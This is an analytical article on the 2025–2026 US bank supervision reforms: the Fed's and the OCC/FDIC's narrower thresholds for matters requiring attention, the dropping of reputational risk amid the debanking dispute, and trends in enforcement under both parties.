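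The FDIC did carry out two of GAO's recommendations after its leadership changed. By August 2025 it had a system for tracking all its recommendations to banks, and by February 2026 it had procedures for managers to consult examination teams before changing important findings at large banks. Neither reform required the new leaders to be stricter with banks, which probably made both easier to accept.

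## What may examiners still criticise after the reforms of 2025 and 2026?

Bank examiners may still comment on any weakness they find, but the officials who took over the agencies in 2025 have limited when examiners can order a bank to fix one. Examiners can now generally do so only if the problem threatens serious financial harm or breaks a law. Incomplete documents or a weak committee no longer justify a "matter requiring attention" (MRA) unless the examiner can connect them to such harm. These limits have applied at the Fed since April 2026 and at the OCC and the FDIC since November.

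### The Fed's new threshold

In October 2025 Aiken and Williams told Fed staff that MRAs should prioritise deficiencies that "could have a material impact on a firm's financial condition", and that more specific guidance would follow. Guynn and Williams issued that guidance on 21 April 2026, replacing the October memo. Staff may now issue an MRA or MRIA over a threat to safety and soundness only if a deficiency, left uncorrected, would create "a significant probability of significant harm" to the bank's finances, or has already done significant harm. For an enforcement action over an unsafe or unsound practice, they must find "an abnormal probability of abnormal harm", or abnormal harm that has already happened, where abnormal means substantially higher than normal or significant.

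The 2013 letter set a much lower standard, under which a point became an MRA if the examiner expected the bank to act on it. Under the new test, a finding about a future harm must meet requirements for both probability and severity, though the memo does not put a number on either. An event that would ruin the bank may fail the test because it is too unlikely, and a frequent small loss fails because it is not severe enough.

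Staff must estimate both parts in good faith, which means having enough evidence to make each estimate plausible. They need not prove an estimate or show that it is the best one available. The Vice Chair for Supervision or her delegate can also grant exceptions where the law permits.

The memo gives two examples of losses that would clearly count as significant harm. One would leave a bank below "well capitalized", the top category in the capital thresholds Congress created in 1991. The other would lead to a large outflow of cash or other liquid assets within a short period. In April, Fed staff were still developing further tests.

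Examiners may apply the capital test at historical cost or at fair value. Fair value reflects any fall in the price of bonds that a bank plans to hold to maturity, so Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) would have failed the test at fair value by a wide margin by the end of 2022. A year earlier, its paper losses were small, and examiners would have had to estimate how they would change if interest rates rose.

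If a bank identifies a deficiency itself and promptly starts a reasonable repair, Fed staff will normally record an observation instead of an MRA, even if the deficiency is serious enough for one. This gives banks a reason to look for their own problems. But supervisors used similar reasoning when they excused SVB's lack of a chief risk officer because the bank was looking for one.

The Fed also encourages banks to report any failure by Fed staff to follow the new principles, either to the head of supervision at their Reserve Bank or to the deputy director in Washington. This gives banks a way to challenge weak findings, but it also gives examiners another reason to leave out findings they are unsure about.

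### The OCC and FDIC rule

The OCC and the FDIC made a similar change by regulation. They proposed it in October 2025, received 36 comments, and issued the final rule on 27 August 2026, effective 2 November. It covers about 3,700 institutions. *Unsafe or Unsound Practices, Matters Requiring Attention* (2026) defines "unsafe or unsound practice", which Congress had left undefined. The practice must be "contrary to generally accepted standards of prudent operation". It must also have materially harmed the bank's financial condition, or be likely, if it continues, to cause such harm or present a material risk of loss to the deposit insurance fund. A single act or omission can qualify.

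The definition adapts a statement that John Horne made to Congress in 1966, when he chaired the Federal Home Loan Bank Board, which supervised savings institutions. Some courts have since relied on his statement. Horne described an imprudent action whose "possible consequences", if nobody stopped it, included "abnormal risk or loss or damage" to an institution, its owners or the insurance funds. The OCC and the FDIC still require imprudence but replaced "possible" with "likely" and "abnormal" with "material". The Fed kept "abnormal" and applied it to the probability of harm as well as to the harm itself. Both versions require a higher probability of harm than Horne's did.

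| Standard | To issue an MRA | To enforce against an unsafe or unsound practice |
|---|---|---|
| Before the reforms | At the Fed, the examiner expects the bank to act; an MRIA may rest on "potential to pose significant risk" | In Horne's words, "possible consequences" of "abnormal risk or loss or damage" |
| Fed, October 2025 | Priority for what "could have a material impact" on financial condition | New interpretation promised |
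| Fed, April 2026 | "Significant probability of significant harm", or significant actual harm | "Abnormal probability of abnormal harm", or abnormal actual harm |
| OCC and FDIC, November 2026 | Imprudent, and "could reasonably be expected to" cause material harm, or already has; or an actual violation of banking law | Imprudent, and "likely" to cause material harm, or already has |

The OCC and the FDIC can also base an MRA or an enforcement action on risk to the deposit insurance fund, which the table leaves out. Enforcement for a violation of law or a breach of fiduciary duty continues as before.

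Commenters disagreed about how probable harm must be to count as "likely". Some wanted a probability of at least 51%, while others thought that supervisors who waited until harm was likely would often act too late. The agencies answered that harm must be more than speculative or merely possible, but they refused to set a percentage or a period within which it must occur. They require "objective facts and sound reasoning" from examiners but not numbers, which they thought would give "a false sense of precision". The Fed, however, tells its staff to estimate probability and severity with whatever tools they have. A banking group with a national bank and a holding company could therefore receive an MRA from one agency and an observation from the other for the same weakness.

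For an MRA, the OCC and the FDIC use a lower standard of harm than "likely". Material harm need only be something that "could reasonably be expected" under current or "reasonably foreseeable" conditions, which need not be the most probable ones. The agencies use SVB as their example, although the Fed supervised it. They argue that throughout 2022 examiners could have regarded a considerable rise in interest rates as reasonably foreseeable and issued an MRA over a bank's vulnerability to it.

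The example shows that the rule would have allowed examiners to make a timely finding. But they already had that power in 2022 and chose to write about SVB's interest-rate models instead.

The agencies count five things as a bank's financial condition: capital, asset quality, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. These are the CAMELS components other than management. Examiners can therefore issue an MRA to a badly run bank only when its management threatens one of these five, puts the insurance fund at risk or breaks the law. The risk of bad publicity does not count unless it affects the bank's finances.

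Examiners may still criticise some weaknesses in planning because they put the deposit insurance fund at risk. A bank without proper arrangements for raising cash in an emergency may suffer no harm in normal times, but it is more likely to fail in a run. The agencies give this as an example of a material risk to the fund, so examiners could still have criticised the emergency funding plans at SVB and Signature Bank under the new rules. They can also criticise weak computer security, such as unsupported operating systems and poor patching, which attackers often exploit and other controls may not make up for. Examiners might still have been able to make some of the 15 technology and vendor findings open at SVB, if they could show how a breach would hurt the bank financially.

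At larger, riskier and more complex banks, a finding requires less harm, and examiners may look at individual business lines. For example, bad loans in one business line may justify an MRA at one of the largest banks, but at a community bank examiners may consider only the loan portfolio as a whole. One commenter objected that this would let small banks take relatively more risk.

The agencies' draft definition would have covered individual bankers as well as banks. Commenters pointed out that an employee who made reckless loans at a very large bank would rarely do material harm to the whole bank, and so might escape punishment and move to a smaller one. The agencies dropped that part of the proposal, and the older standards still apply to individuals.

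### Broken laws and optional advice

Examiners from the OCC or the FDIC can issue a matter requiring attention (MRA) for any actual violation of a "banking or banking-related law or regulation", without having to predict harm. This covers laws on money laundering, sanctions and fair lending, but not zoning or environmental laws. Breaches of federal consumer finance law at banks with more than $10 billion in assets are an exception, because another agency handles them. Fed examiners can also still act on violations of law, because the Fed's threshold applies only to findings about safety and soundness.

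The OCC and the FDIC say they will use MRAs only for "substantive" violations. They include:

- violations that form a pattern or are widespread in the bank or a business line
- violations with more than a minimal effect on the bank's finances, its records or its customers
- violations that call for more than minimal repayments to the people affected
- misconduct or self-dealing by insiders.

Examiners can tell a bank to correct a smaller violation without issuing an MRA. If an FDIC-supervised bank has not corrected the violation by a later examination, the FDIC can issue an MRA.

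The agencies say that departing from guidelines, such as their general safety and soundness guidelines, is not a violation. The same reasoning seems to cover the OCC's heightened standards for large banks, which are also guidelines. OCC examiners had told GAO that those standards made it easier to escalate poor governance. Examiners can still use the standards to describe prudent practice, but to issue an MRA they would also have to show the risk of material harm.

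Examiners can still raise concerns below these thresholds as supervisory observations, the category that the Fed abolished in 2013. At the OCC and the FDIC, examiners cannot require a plan in response to an observation or track what the bank does about it, and managers need not show it to the board. Examiners also cannot issue an MRA because a bank has repeatedly ignored the same observation, unless something changes at the bank or around it. One commenter asked the agencies to allow escalation in such cases, but the agencies refused, saying that banks must use their own judgement about improvements that no MRA or enforcement action requires.

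The agencies also say that failing to fix an MRA is not, by itself, an unsafe or unsound practice. This weakens the FDIC's 2023 instruction to consider enforcement over uncorrected findings. The examiner would now have to show that the underlying practice was likely to cause material harm, broke a law, or gave some other legal ground for action.

### One bank under the old and new standards

Suppose a bank has $10 billion in risk-weighted assets and $1.2 billion of capital, all of it common equity. Its total capital ratio is 12%, above the 10% it needs to be well capitalized. Examiners find that it has documented its interest-rate models poorly. Nobody at the bank can explain some of the assumptions about how long depositors will leave money in their accounts.

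Before the reforms, a Fed examiner who wanted the bank to act would have issued an MRA, perhaps requiring the board to have the models documented and independently reviewed by a certain date. The examiner did not have to estimate what the bank might lose. Today, without an estimate of harm, the examiner can write only an observation that the documentation is incomplete, and the bank does not have to fix it.

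Now suppose the examiner calculates that a foreseeable rise in interest rates would reduce the value of the bank's bonds by $150 million. Ignoring tax and assuming unchanged risk-weighted assets, capital would fall to $1.05 billion, or 10.5%. The bank would still be well capitalized, so the loss would not meet the Fed's capital test. Meeting that test is enough to show significant harm, but it isn't required. The examiner could argue that losing an eighth of the bank's capital is significant, or that a loss of this size might frighten uninsured depositors into withdrawing their money, which could meet the liquidity test. Another examiner might reasonably disagree, and the bank would have good grounds for an appeal.

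With a loss of $300 million, capital would fall to $900 million, or 9%. At fair value the bank would no longer be well capitalized, even if it planned to hold every bond to maturity and its reported capital ratio had not changed. Any loss above $200 million would have the same effect.

| What the examiner can show | Before the reforms | Fed now | OCC or FDIC now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor documentation only | MRA on the documents | Observation | Observation |
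| Plausible loss of $150 million (capital 10.5%) | MRA on the models, the exposure or both | MRA if the examiner can argue that the harm is significant without the capital test | MRA if the loss would be material for this bank and its conduct was imprudent |
| Plausible loss of $300 million (capital 9%) | MRA or MRIA | Harm established; MRA or MRIA if the probability is also significant | Strong case for an MRA if the conduct was imprudent |

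Even with the larger loss, the Fed examiner still has to connect the deficiency to the harm, because bad documentation does not make bonds lose value. The examiner could say that the bank cannot measure its exposure and is therefore likely to keep too much of it, or could criticise the exposure directly. A direct criticism might require the board to reduce the loss that the bank would suffer if interest rates rose by two percentage points. Reducing that loss would do more for the bank's safety than a better manual, and the reformers want examiners to write findings of this kind.

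Enforcement would be harder. At the Fed, a fall to 9% shows significant harm, but an unsafe or unsound practice requires abnormal harm, and the memo does not specify how much worse abnormal harm must be. At the OCC or the FDIC, the examiner would have to show that the loss was likely, not just reasonably foreseeable. If the bank had noticed the weakness itself and promptly begun a reasonable repair, a Fed examiner would normally record only an observation, even with $300 million at risk.

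### Closing old findings

The Fed has also applied the new approach to existing findings. Bowman (2026) testified to the House in June 2026 that staff had reviewed every outstanding MRA. She said they found that many concerned procedures or documentation rather than threats to safety and soundness, and that others held banks to the best practices of much larger and more complex firms. She did not say how many findings the Fed had closed or downgraded.

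The Fed's published totals give only a rough idea. Between mid-2024 and the end of 2025, the number of open findings fell by more than half at large firms and by more than a quarter at small banking organisations. These are net changes, counting any new findings, and they came before the review that began in February 2026. The period also includes about a year before Bowman took charge of supervision, so she cannot be responsible for all of the decline.

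The Fed has also made it easier to close a finding, mainly by relying on banks' internal auditors. Its October memo required staff to rely on any audit department with a satisfactory rating. The April version partly restored the earlier check. Staff must now assess the auditors' work on the fix in question before relying on it, and they can test the fix themselves if the bank has no internal audit or the auditors have not confirmed it.

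Staff are still not allowed to wait to see whether a repair lasts. That does little harm when a failed repair is soon obvious, as with a missing report. It is riskier for an emergency funding plan, which may not get a real test until depositors are withdrawing their money.

The OCC and the FDIC agree that examiners have often kept findings open too long after a bank fixed the problem, but they left the question of when to close findings out of their rule. They said they would address comments on this outside the rule, where changes were warranted.

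The Fed has also restricted comparisons between banks. At the largest firms, a horizontal review, which compares several banks, can now go ahead only if the Fed's deputy director of supervision decides that its benefits outweigh its costs. Examiners must judge each bank against supervisory expectations, not against the best bank in the group, and must share the results with the banks confidentially. Sharing the results should help banks see where they stand. But supervisors learned a great deal from comparing banks in the 2009 stress tests, and they may now do so less often.

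### Ratings that depend less on management

A weakness that no longer justifies an MRA can still affect a bank's rating. The OCC and the FDIC allow examiners to cite the facts behind an observation, or a minor violation, to support a rating. The agencies considered requiring an MRA or enforcement action whenever a bank's composite CAMELS rating fell to 3 or worse, but left this out of the final rule, so a bank could receive a poor rating without an order to fix the cause.

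The agencies are also changing the ratings themselves, partly by limiting how much management counts in composite ratings. The Fed's November 2025 revision of the LFI rating for large holding companies has a more direct effect. A firm can now keep its "well managed" status with one of its three grades at the milder of the two deficient levels, provided the other two are satisfactory. Most open findings at large firms had concerned governance and controls, so many firms with plenty of capital and liquidity stood to benefit.

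A deficient grade still stands after this change, and the Fed can still act on it. But a bank with poor controls can now more easily buy other companies while it fixes those controls. That is reasonable if the fix is a slow technology project, but harder to defend if the controls are already inadequate for the bank's current size, as they were at SVB.

In May 2026, the council through which federal and state supervisors coordinate proposed an overhaul of CAMELS that would apply to banks of every size. Bowman, who leads the council, told the House that the rating system had hardly changed since 1979, and that the proposal would replace subjective judgements of management with measurable factors. In August, the OCC and the FDIC put off any changes to their own rating processes because the proposal was still pending. Measurable factors would make ratings more consistent across banks, but the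 easiest things to measure about managers are often the results of their past decisions, and SVB's managers looked successful by that standard until 2022.

### Fewer staff and five regions

Bowman calculated the planned 30% cut in the Fed's supervision division from its "previous authorized headcount", according to the memo quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Fed’s Bowman Moves to Reduce Bank-Supervision Unit By About 30%* (2025). If some of those posts were vacant, less than 30% of the current staff would have to leave. The cut is still much deeper than the 10% reduction planned for the Fed as a whole, as Banking Dive pointed out.

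Michael Barr thinks the cuts will "erode supervisors' ability to be forward-looking", American Banker reported. The new threshold strengthens his objection, because estimating the probability and size of a loss takes specialists and models, whereas an examiner can notice a missing document without much help. The Fed is asking for more of this specialist work while planning to employ fewer people in the division that directs it. Bowman would answer that examiners will save time by dropping trivial findings. Neither side has published figures on how much time those findings took.

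In October 2026, Bowman announced a reorganisation meant to fix the divided authority that both Barr's review and Starling's inquiry had described. Policy comes from Washington, but the 12 regional Reserve Banks carry out and oversee most examinations. 杨 explains in *美联储拟大改银行监管机制* that the Fed will group this work into five regions, each with one leader responsible for all the work there. Reserve Bank employees will still examine the banks, but the Reserve Bank presidents' role in overseeing them will change.

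Bowman also plans to use fewer committees. She said they had allowed people to avoid responsibility and left examiners with little reason to act promptly. The memorandum that SVB never received supports her point, since a single leader could have sent it sooner. But that leader could also have decided not to send it, and fewer colleagues would have been in a position to object.

The Fed was due to consider later in the year whether to raise the asset thresholds at which stricter standards begin, and whether to update them every five years for inflation and economic growth. Higher thresholds would let banks grow larger before those standards applied to them.

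### Are weak processes an early warning?

Bowman argues that findings about procedures distracted bankers and examiners from serious financial risks and discouraged innovation. The mix of findings open at SVB is good evidence for the first point. One supporter of the OCC and FDIC rule added that heavy use of MRAs had moved decisions from public rulemaking into private instructions to individual banks. But in a February 2026 speech, Bowman called risk management "essential" and said the Fed would continue to issue findings about it "where appropriate", according to *Fed Vice Chair Details Plan to Tailor Bank Regulation and Supervision*.

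Under the reforms, the OCC also expects to issue fewer MRAs and estimates that its banks will probably save more than $100 million a year, partly on consultants who can charge up to $1,200 an hour. But at $100 million a year, banks would need about 160 years to save what the FDIC expected SVB's failure to cost its insurance fund. The case for the rule therefore depends mostly on whether it makes failures less common.

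The OCC acknowledges that the narrower standard could delay the discovery of risks and, in extreme cases, contribute to a failure. It thinks this is unlikely, because examiners will concentrate on the risks most likely to cause serious trouble, and says failures might become rarer. It says the effect will ultimately depend on its own policies and oversight and on how banks' managers respond. The OCC's bulletin to banks, *Unsafe or Unsound Practices and Matters Requiring Attention* (2026), says that the standard narrows the grounds for an MRA but still lets examiners identify risks proactively.

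Opponents told the OCC and the FDIC that weak policies and procedures can be early signs of financial trouble. Barr had made a similar argument. The agencies replied that these commenters had not shown such a link, and that their claims were "not consistent with the agencies' supervisory experience". They added that examiners could still record such weaknesses as observations, or issue an MRA if a weakness met the new test.

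The first part of this reply is fair. Weak controls are common, and most banks that have them do not fail. But the agencies did not publish evidence for their own view either, and they are much better placed to do so because they have years of confidential findings. They could check whether banks criticised for weak processes later lost more money than similar banks that were not.

Commenters also worried that banks would cut spending on controls to raise profits. The agencies answered that they expect banks to operate prudently and that they would deal with any material financial risk. They can do so only if examiners recognise the risk in time, which is hardest when a bank is making money. Before the 2008 crisis, for example, examiners let a strong-looking bank keep using untested risk models. To stop such a bank today, an examiner would first have to show how the untested models could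 lead to significant harm, using evidence from years when the bank had hardly any losses.

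## Why was reputational risk dropped?

In 2025 US bank supervisors stopped criticising banks over reputational risk, the risk that bad publicity about a bank or its customers will harm the bank. The officials who dropped it thought examiners learned little from it about a bank's safety. They also believed examiners had used it to push banks into closing the accounts of lawful but unpopular customers. Some evidence supports the first belief. A few well-known episodes support the second, but nobody has established how common such pressure was.

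### How an examiner could use it

Supervisors began treating reputation as a separate risk in the 1990s. The OCC made it one of nine kinds of risk when it reorganised its examinations in 1995, according to the OCC and FDIC's final rule (Federal Register, 2026). The Fed listed it as one of six in guidance that November. The Fed's definition covered negative publicity, "whether true or not", that could drive away a bank's customers, reduce its revenue or lead to expensive lawsuits (Federal Reserve, *Prohibition on Use of Reputation Risk or Other Supervisory Tools*, 2026).

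Under that definition, an examiner could object to a customer that had broken no law and always repaid its loans. Suppose a small bank has as a customer a licensed payday lender, which makes short, expensive loans to people waiting for their wages. An examiner asks the bank's managers whether they have considered how the relationship looks to the public. The managers know this examiner will soon rate them, and the account earns little, so they close it. The examiner didn't order them to and may not have written anything down. The lender may never find out why it lost its account, because what examiners tell a bank is confidential.

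The examiner may have had a good reason to ask. A bank that handles payments for a dishonest merchant can end up paying refunds and legal costs, and complaints about the merchant often come before proof. Examiners could cite reputational risk when they had a suspicion they could not yet support, or when they simply disliked a customer's business.

### How it became a partisan issue

In 2013 the Justice Department began Operation Choke Point, an investigation of banks and payment companies that handled money for merchants suspected of fraud. Payday lenders and gun dealers complained that banks were dropping lawful businesses too. They pointed to a 2011 FDIC article that listed both trades among those associated with high-risk payments. In 2014 staff of the Republican-led House Oversight Committee published a report on the department's operation with the question "Illegally Choking Off Legitimate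 Businesses?" in its title.

Two internal investigations in 2015 found less than the critics had alleged. The Justice Department's ethics office cleared the department's lawyers of professional misconduct. The FDIC's inspector general concluded that the FDIC had played an inconsequential role in the operation, but also found that FDIC staff had not always followed written policy when dealing with banks that served payday lenders, and that some officials strongly disapproved of payday lending. The Justice Department ended the operation in 2017.

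A 2025 study by Sachdeva and colleagues in the *Journal of Financial Economics*, which the OCC cites in the Federal Register, suggests that the pressure led targeted banks to lend less to the affected firms or drop them. The firms found credit at other banks on similar terms, so they suffered no lasting harm. The OCC points out that having to find a new bank still burdened the firms, and that it would have been harder if supervisors had pressured more banks.

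Some large banks had themselves decided not to finance Arctic drilling or certain gun makers. At the end of President Trump's first term, the OCC tried to restrict such decisions with its fair access rule. The rule, completed on 14 January 2021, would have required the largest banks to assess each customer on measurable risks and not to refuse whole lawful industries. The OCC paused it two weeks later, after President Biden took office, and it never took effect.

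Crypto-assets revived the dispute. In 2022 supervisors told banks to notify them before starting crypto business, and the FDIC wrote to about two dozen banks asking them to pause or not expand such plans. In January 2023, after the crypto exchange FTX collapsed, the three federal bank supervisors warned that holding crypto-assets was probably unsafe for a bank. They added that they were not prohibiting or discouraging banks from serving any lawful type of customer.

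Crypto companies nevertheless called this "Operation Choke Point 2.0". The FDIC's letters mostly concerned products that banks wanted to offer rather than crypto companies' accounts, and supervisors also had financial reasons for caution. But a bank that had just received such a letter might well have hesitated to accept a crypto company as a customer. In 2025 the Republican staff of the House Financial Services Committee used the name in the title of a report. Jonathan Gould, by then Comptroller of the Currency, said in the OCC's *Comptroller Issues Statement on Congressional Debanking Report* (2025) that the report "confirms what many have long suspected" about the Biden administration.

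By then "debanking" had become the usual word for refusing or closing accounts because of a customer's politics, religion or lawful business. Debanking is difficult to prove in any single case because banks also close accounts when they suspect money laundering, and the law often forbids them to say so.

### How the agencies removed it

| Date | Step | Legal form |
|---|---|---|
| 20 March 2025 | The OCC announces that it will stop examining for reputational risk | Bulletin, not legally binding |
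| 23 June 2025 | The Fed makes the same announcement and begins revising its manuals | Statement of policy |
| 7 August 2025 | President Trump signs Executive Order 14331, on fair banking | Order to the agencies |
| 30 October 2025 | The OCC and the FDIC publish a proposed rule | Proposal |
| 26 February 2026 | The Fed publishes its own proposed rule, with comments due by 27 April | Proposal |
| 7 April 2026 | The OCC and the FDIC issue their final rule | Regulation, in force since 9 June 2026 |
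| 2 June 2026 | The agencies remove the term from documents they share | Revised guidance |

The OCC and the Fed had therefore dropped reputational risk before the president told them to. The executive order went further by also directing regulators to identify institutions whose past or present policies "require, encourage or otherwise influence" debanking, according to *OCC Releases Initial Findings From Debanking Review*, a note by the law firm Cooley. The order also describes Operation Choke Point as "well-documented and systemic", which goes beyond what the investigators found in 2015.

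Under their final rule, the OCC and the FDIC may not "criticize, formally or informally, or take adverse action against" a bank on the basis of reputational risk. Adverse action includes a spoken remark by an examiner, a lower rating, a refused licence or a higher capital requirement. The agencies also may not encourage a bank to drop a customer because of the customer's political, social, cultural or religious views, or solely because the customer is in a lawful but politically disfavoured business.

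The agencies deliberately kept the word "solely" in that last prohibition. An examiner can still tell a bank that it has lent too much to one industry, even an unpopular one, if the loans threaten its finances. Sanctions and money-laundering laws still apply, but examiners may not use them as a pretext. To detect a pretext, the agencies will look for poorly supported reasons, different treatment of similar banks, and demands that would shut a whole group out of banking. The list is sensible, but the agencies will apply it to their own staff, mostly in confidence.

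The OCC and the FDIC define reputational risk as a threat to public perception for reasons "not clearly and directly related to the financial or operational condition" of the bank. Examiners can therefore still act if depositors might lose faith in a bank's solvency or its computer systems. The Federal Reserve proposed to keep its 1995 definition, which has no such exception. It argued that examiners could address the same dangers by treating them as credit, liquidity, operational or legal risks. Fed examiners have had to work without considering reputational risk since the June 2025 announcement, whether or not there is a final rule.

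### How often did examiners cite it?

The OCC found that, over about ten years, its examiners listed reputation as a concern in roughly 17% of MRAs, but as the primary concern in only 1.25%, or fewer than 30 a year. Most of these MRAs also listed other risks, so the OCC thought it might have issued just as many if examiners had not considered reputational risk. The table gives some of the yearly figures from the Federal Register.

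| Year | Reputation as primary concern | Reputation as secondary concern |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 0.65% | 2.14% |
| 2017 | 1.50% | 23.96% |
| 2020 | 1.88% | 19.91% |
| 2022 | 1.10% | 19.60% |
| 2024 | 0.65% | 14.68% |
| 2025 | 0.00% | 2.19% |

The OCC does not explain the jump in 2017. Such a large change in one year may well reflect a change in how examiners filled in their forms. The share then fell gradually, and it was somewhat lower under Biden than in the previous four years. If Biden's appointees used reputation to punish disfavoured industries, they did not do it by issuing more MRAs.

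The Fed found far fewer cases. It searched its MRAs and MRIAs for the word "reputation", calculated the share of examinations each year that had produced at least one such finding, and added up the yearly percentages over ten years. The totals were 4.6% for US holding companies, 2.5% for foreign banks and 1.5% for state member banks. If the Fed has described its method correctly, the average for holding companies was less than 0.5% a year. The OCC counted a category on a form instead of searching for a word, so the two agencies' figures are not comparable.

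Neither count includes the conversation with the payday lender's bank, because the examiner in that example wrote no finding. The FDIC says it lacks the information to count how often it pressed banks this way. It expects the new rule to have a small economic effect.

### Did supervisors lose anything useful?

The OCC found that its old ratings for reputational risk had not helped to predict bank failures once it took account of each bank's CAMELS ratings. Neither had MRAs that mentioned reputation. This is the best evidence for removal, but an examiner who worried about a bank's reputation could also have lowered its management rating, which is part of CAMELS. The test would then not have shown that the worry about reputation helped to predict failure. Bad publicity can also do a bank serious harm without making it fail. The OCC concedes that no such analysis could completely settle the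 matter.

The OCC also used software to score how subjective its examiners' writing was. On a scale from 0 to 1, MRAs that mentioned reputation scored 0.43, and the others scored 0.33. This difference proves little, because anyone writing about public opinion will probably use more subjective language.

Opponents of the rule pointed to the failures of 2023, when banks collapsed because depositors lost confidence. The agencies answered that those depositors were worried about the banks' finances, which examiners may still criticise. This was true of Silicon Valley Bank, whose customers had good reason to fear its bond losses. A scandal with no obvious financial side is harder for examiners to address under the rule. An examiner who fears that large depositors will leave when they learn about a notorious client must now show a clear and direct link to the bank's finances. That link will be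 clear once deposits start leaving, but a warning is much less useful by then.

Other commenters worried about misconduct, such as opening accounts that customers never asked for. They said examiners had used reputational risk to step in before a bad practice spread. The agencies replied that fraud, discrimination and predatory practices remain illegal, and that examiners will keep checking for them. So examiners lose the ability to step in only when conduct is lawful, or not yet provably unlawful, but would disgust the public if it came out. Supervisors admit they were poor at predicting what the public would object to.

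Some commenters wanted clearer standards instead of a ban. The agencies said that nobody had proposed a workable way to measure reputational risk, and that they knew of none.

Gould (2026), in *Full Remarks of Jonathan V. Gould*, made the political argument most bluntly, telling the FDIC's board that regulators and banks had "too often" used reputational risk as a pretext. In a January speech, *Modernizing supervision and regulation*, Bowman (2026) said supervisors had "misused" it against politically disfavoured activities, though she gave no examples. The case for removal does not depend on how often this happened, because an examiner who judges what the public will find offensive has to take a side in disputes unrelated to banking. The examiner does this in private, and no test could show the judgement to be wrong. The losing side then has reason to distrust supervisors.

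### Has the pressure ended or changed direction?

The final rule limits only what supervisors do. Several commenters wanted the OCC and the FDIC to stop banks from dropping customers on their own initiative, but the agencies refused, saying this was outside the rule's scope. However, the OCC was already examining banks' decisions to drop customers under the executive order.

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) reviewed the nine largest banks it supervises and published preliminary findings in December 2025. It said that between 2020 and 2023 the banks had made "inappropriate distinctions" between customers because of their lawful business (Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor, *OCC Issues Preliminary Findings on Its Supervisory Review*, 2025). Adam Levitin, a law professor at Georgetown University, called the findings a "nothing burger" (Banking Dive). He said the OCC had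 found only that the banks gave some industries extra scrutiny, not that they refused to serve them, and he said the banks' conduct was entirely legal.

The full report, in October 2026, partly answered him. *Top regulator says big banks rejected customers over politics* (Brown, 2026) describes a review of nearly 100,000 complaints and 420,000 pages of bank documents. PNC refused a credit line to a media company after employees objected to its conservative owners. JPMorgan Chase repeatedly turned down a conservative retailer, and employees later removed references to its politics from the bank's records. Capital One declined to serve a gun rights organisation and groups that supported abortion rights.

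These cases are good evidence that politics influenced some decisions against both sides. But the OCC could not say how common this was, and some of its examples are weak. For example, TD Bank's staff had doubts about an anti-immigration group that wanted a pandemic relief loan, but the group withdrew because it did not qualify. Gould called the report "irrefutable evidence" of discrimination. Compliance Week's *Banking experts see Trump’s fingerprints on OCC’s ‘debanking’ report* (2026) reports that some experts saw political motives in the OCC's report and considered reputational risk very real.

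Levitin's point about the law is harder to answer. Federal law forbids lenders from discriminating by religion but has no general ban on refusing customers because of their politics. The OCC can cite its statutory duty to ensure "fair access to financial services", which it also relied on for the January 2021 rule, but it has not yet turned that duty into a rule for banks.

Supervisors can press banks without citing reputational risk. The OCC may consider debanking when it decides on licences and assesses how well banks serve their communities, according to the trade site CeFPro Connect. Gould says he is considering further regulatory and supervisory changes. The Small Business Administration has ordered the lenders in its programmes to stop debanking and report on their compliance, according to ICBA's *OCC releases findings on large bank debanking activities* (2025). In American Banker's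 *Gould focuses on OCC role in debanking fracas*, Gould denies that he wants to "micromanage" banks and says he is concerned only with decisions that seem to have no business reason.

A bank that needs a licence may be as unwilling to argue with the OCC about a gun maker today as it was about a payday lender in 2013. The OCC found that Bank of America tried to win back a private prison company after Trump returned to office, although the risk to the bank's reputation had hardly changed. Trump also has a personal dispute with JPMorgan Chase, one of the nine banks. He sued it in January 2026, claiming that it had closed his accounts for political reasons, which the bank denies.

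Many people would find it easier to defend telling a bank not to reject a lawful customer over politics than telling it to drop one. But a supervisor must still decide, from internal emails and often years later, whether a bank acted out of prejudice or caution. The final rule gives banks some protection, because it also forbids the OCC and the FDIC to encourage a bank to take on a customer because of that customer's political views. Banks have less protection against a change of government. Winston & Strawn's *OCC Releases Preliminary Findings From Debanking Investigation* warns that a bank that follows today's instructions may be punished for it later. Something similar is happening to the nine banks, which the OCC now faults for policies on reputational risk that they wrote while its own examiners were still assessing it.

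## Does supervision really swing with the party in power, and does it matter for bank safety?

The number of formal enforcement actions fell under both parties in the decade to 2025, although many people describe US bank supervision as stricter under Democratic presidents and more lenient under Republican ones. The statements of the officials in charge do fit that description. Michael Barr wanted examiners to act with speed and force, while Randal Quarles before him and Michelle Bowman after him wanted them to have better grounds before they acted.

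### A decline under both parties

In the Brookings analysis of enforcement, published in July 2026, Aaron Klein and Cameron Connell counted the formal actions on the public lists of the Fed, the OCC and the FDIC from 2015 to 2025, and averaged the yearly totals over the tenure of each official in charge. At all three agencies, the average was lower under Biden-era officials than under their immediate predecessors. At the Fed, the number has fallen by more than 58% since Daniel Tarullo led supervision. Klein had no obvious reason to make Biden's regulators look soft. He worked at the Treasury under President Obama and helped write the Dodd-Frank Act, according to Roland (2026), in *US bank regulators' enforcement actions fell over last decade, study says*.

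Klein and Connell also compared the three years before the pandemic with the three years from 2023. Banking Dive reports the averages:

| Agency | Formal actions a year, 2017–2019 | Formal actions a year, 2023–2025 | Change in actions | Change in number of banks, 2015–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fed | 81 | 42 | −48% | −16% |
| FDIC | 168 | 126 | −25% | −31% |
| OCC | 91 | 95 | +4% | −36% |
| All three | 341 | 263 | −23% | −30% |

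The OCC's small increase comes almost entirely from 2024, when its total number of actions jumped. Klein and Connell sorted the actions by type and found no clear reason for the jump. In 2025 the total returned to its earlier downward trend.

The periods in the table don't match presidencies, so they are a poor test of whether party matters. The later period includes a year under President Trump, and the earlier one began with Obama's appointees still in some of the top posts. The averages for each official are a better test, though a new official inherits cases from the last one and may leave before finishing his own. The pandemic also interrupted examinations, which should have lowered the count in Quarles's last two years, yet the average under Barr was even lower.

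The drop in the number of banks also makes enforcement harder to compare over time. Klein and Connell are unsure whether this should matter, since ten banks that merge into five still have the same assets. Per bank, enforcement rose at the OCC, stayed roughly flat at the FDIC and fell at the Fed, whose decline relative to the other two is even sharper on this measure.

Klein and Connell suspect that the Fed has become lenient. The small state-chartered banks it supervises are much like those the FDIC supervises, so it would be odd if only the Fed's banks had started to behave so much better. These banks can choose between the two agencies, and Klein and Connell wonder whether the Fed is attracting them by enforcing less.

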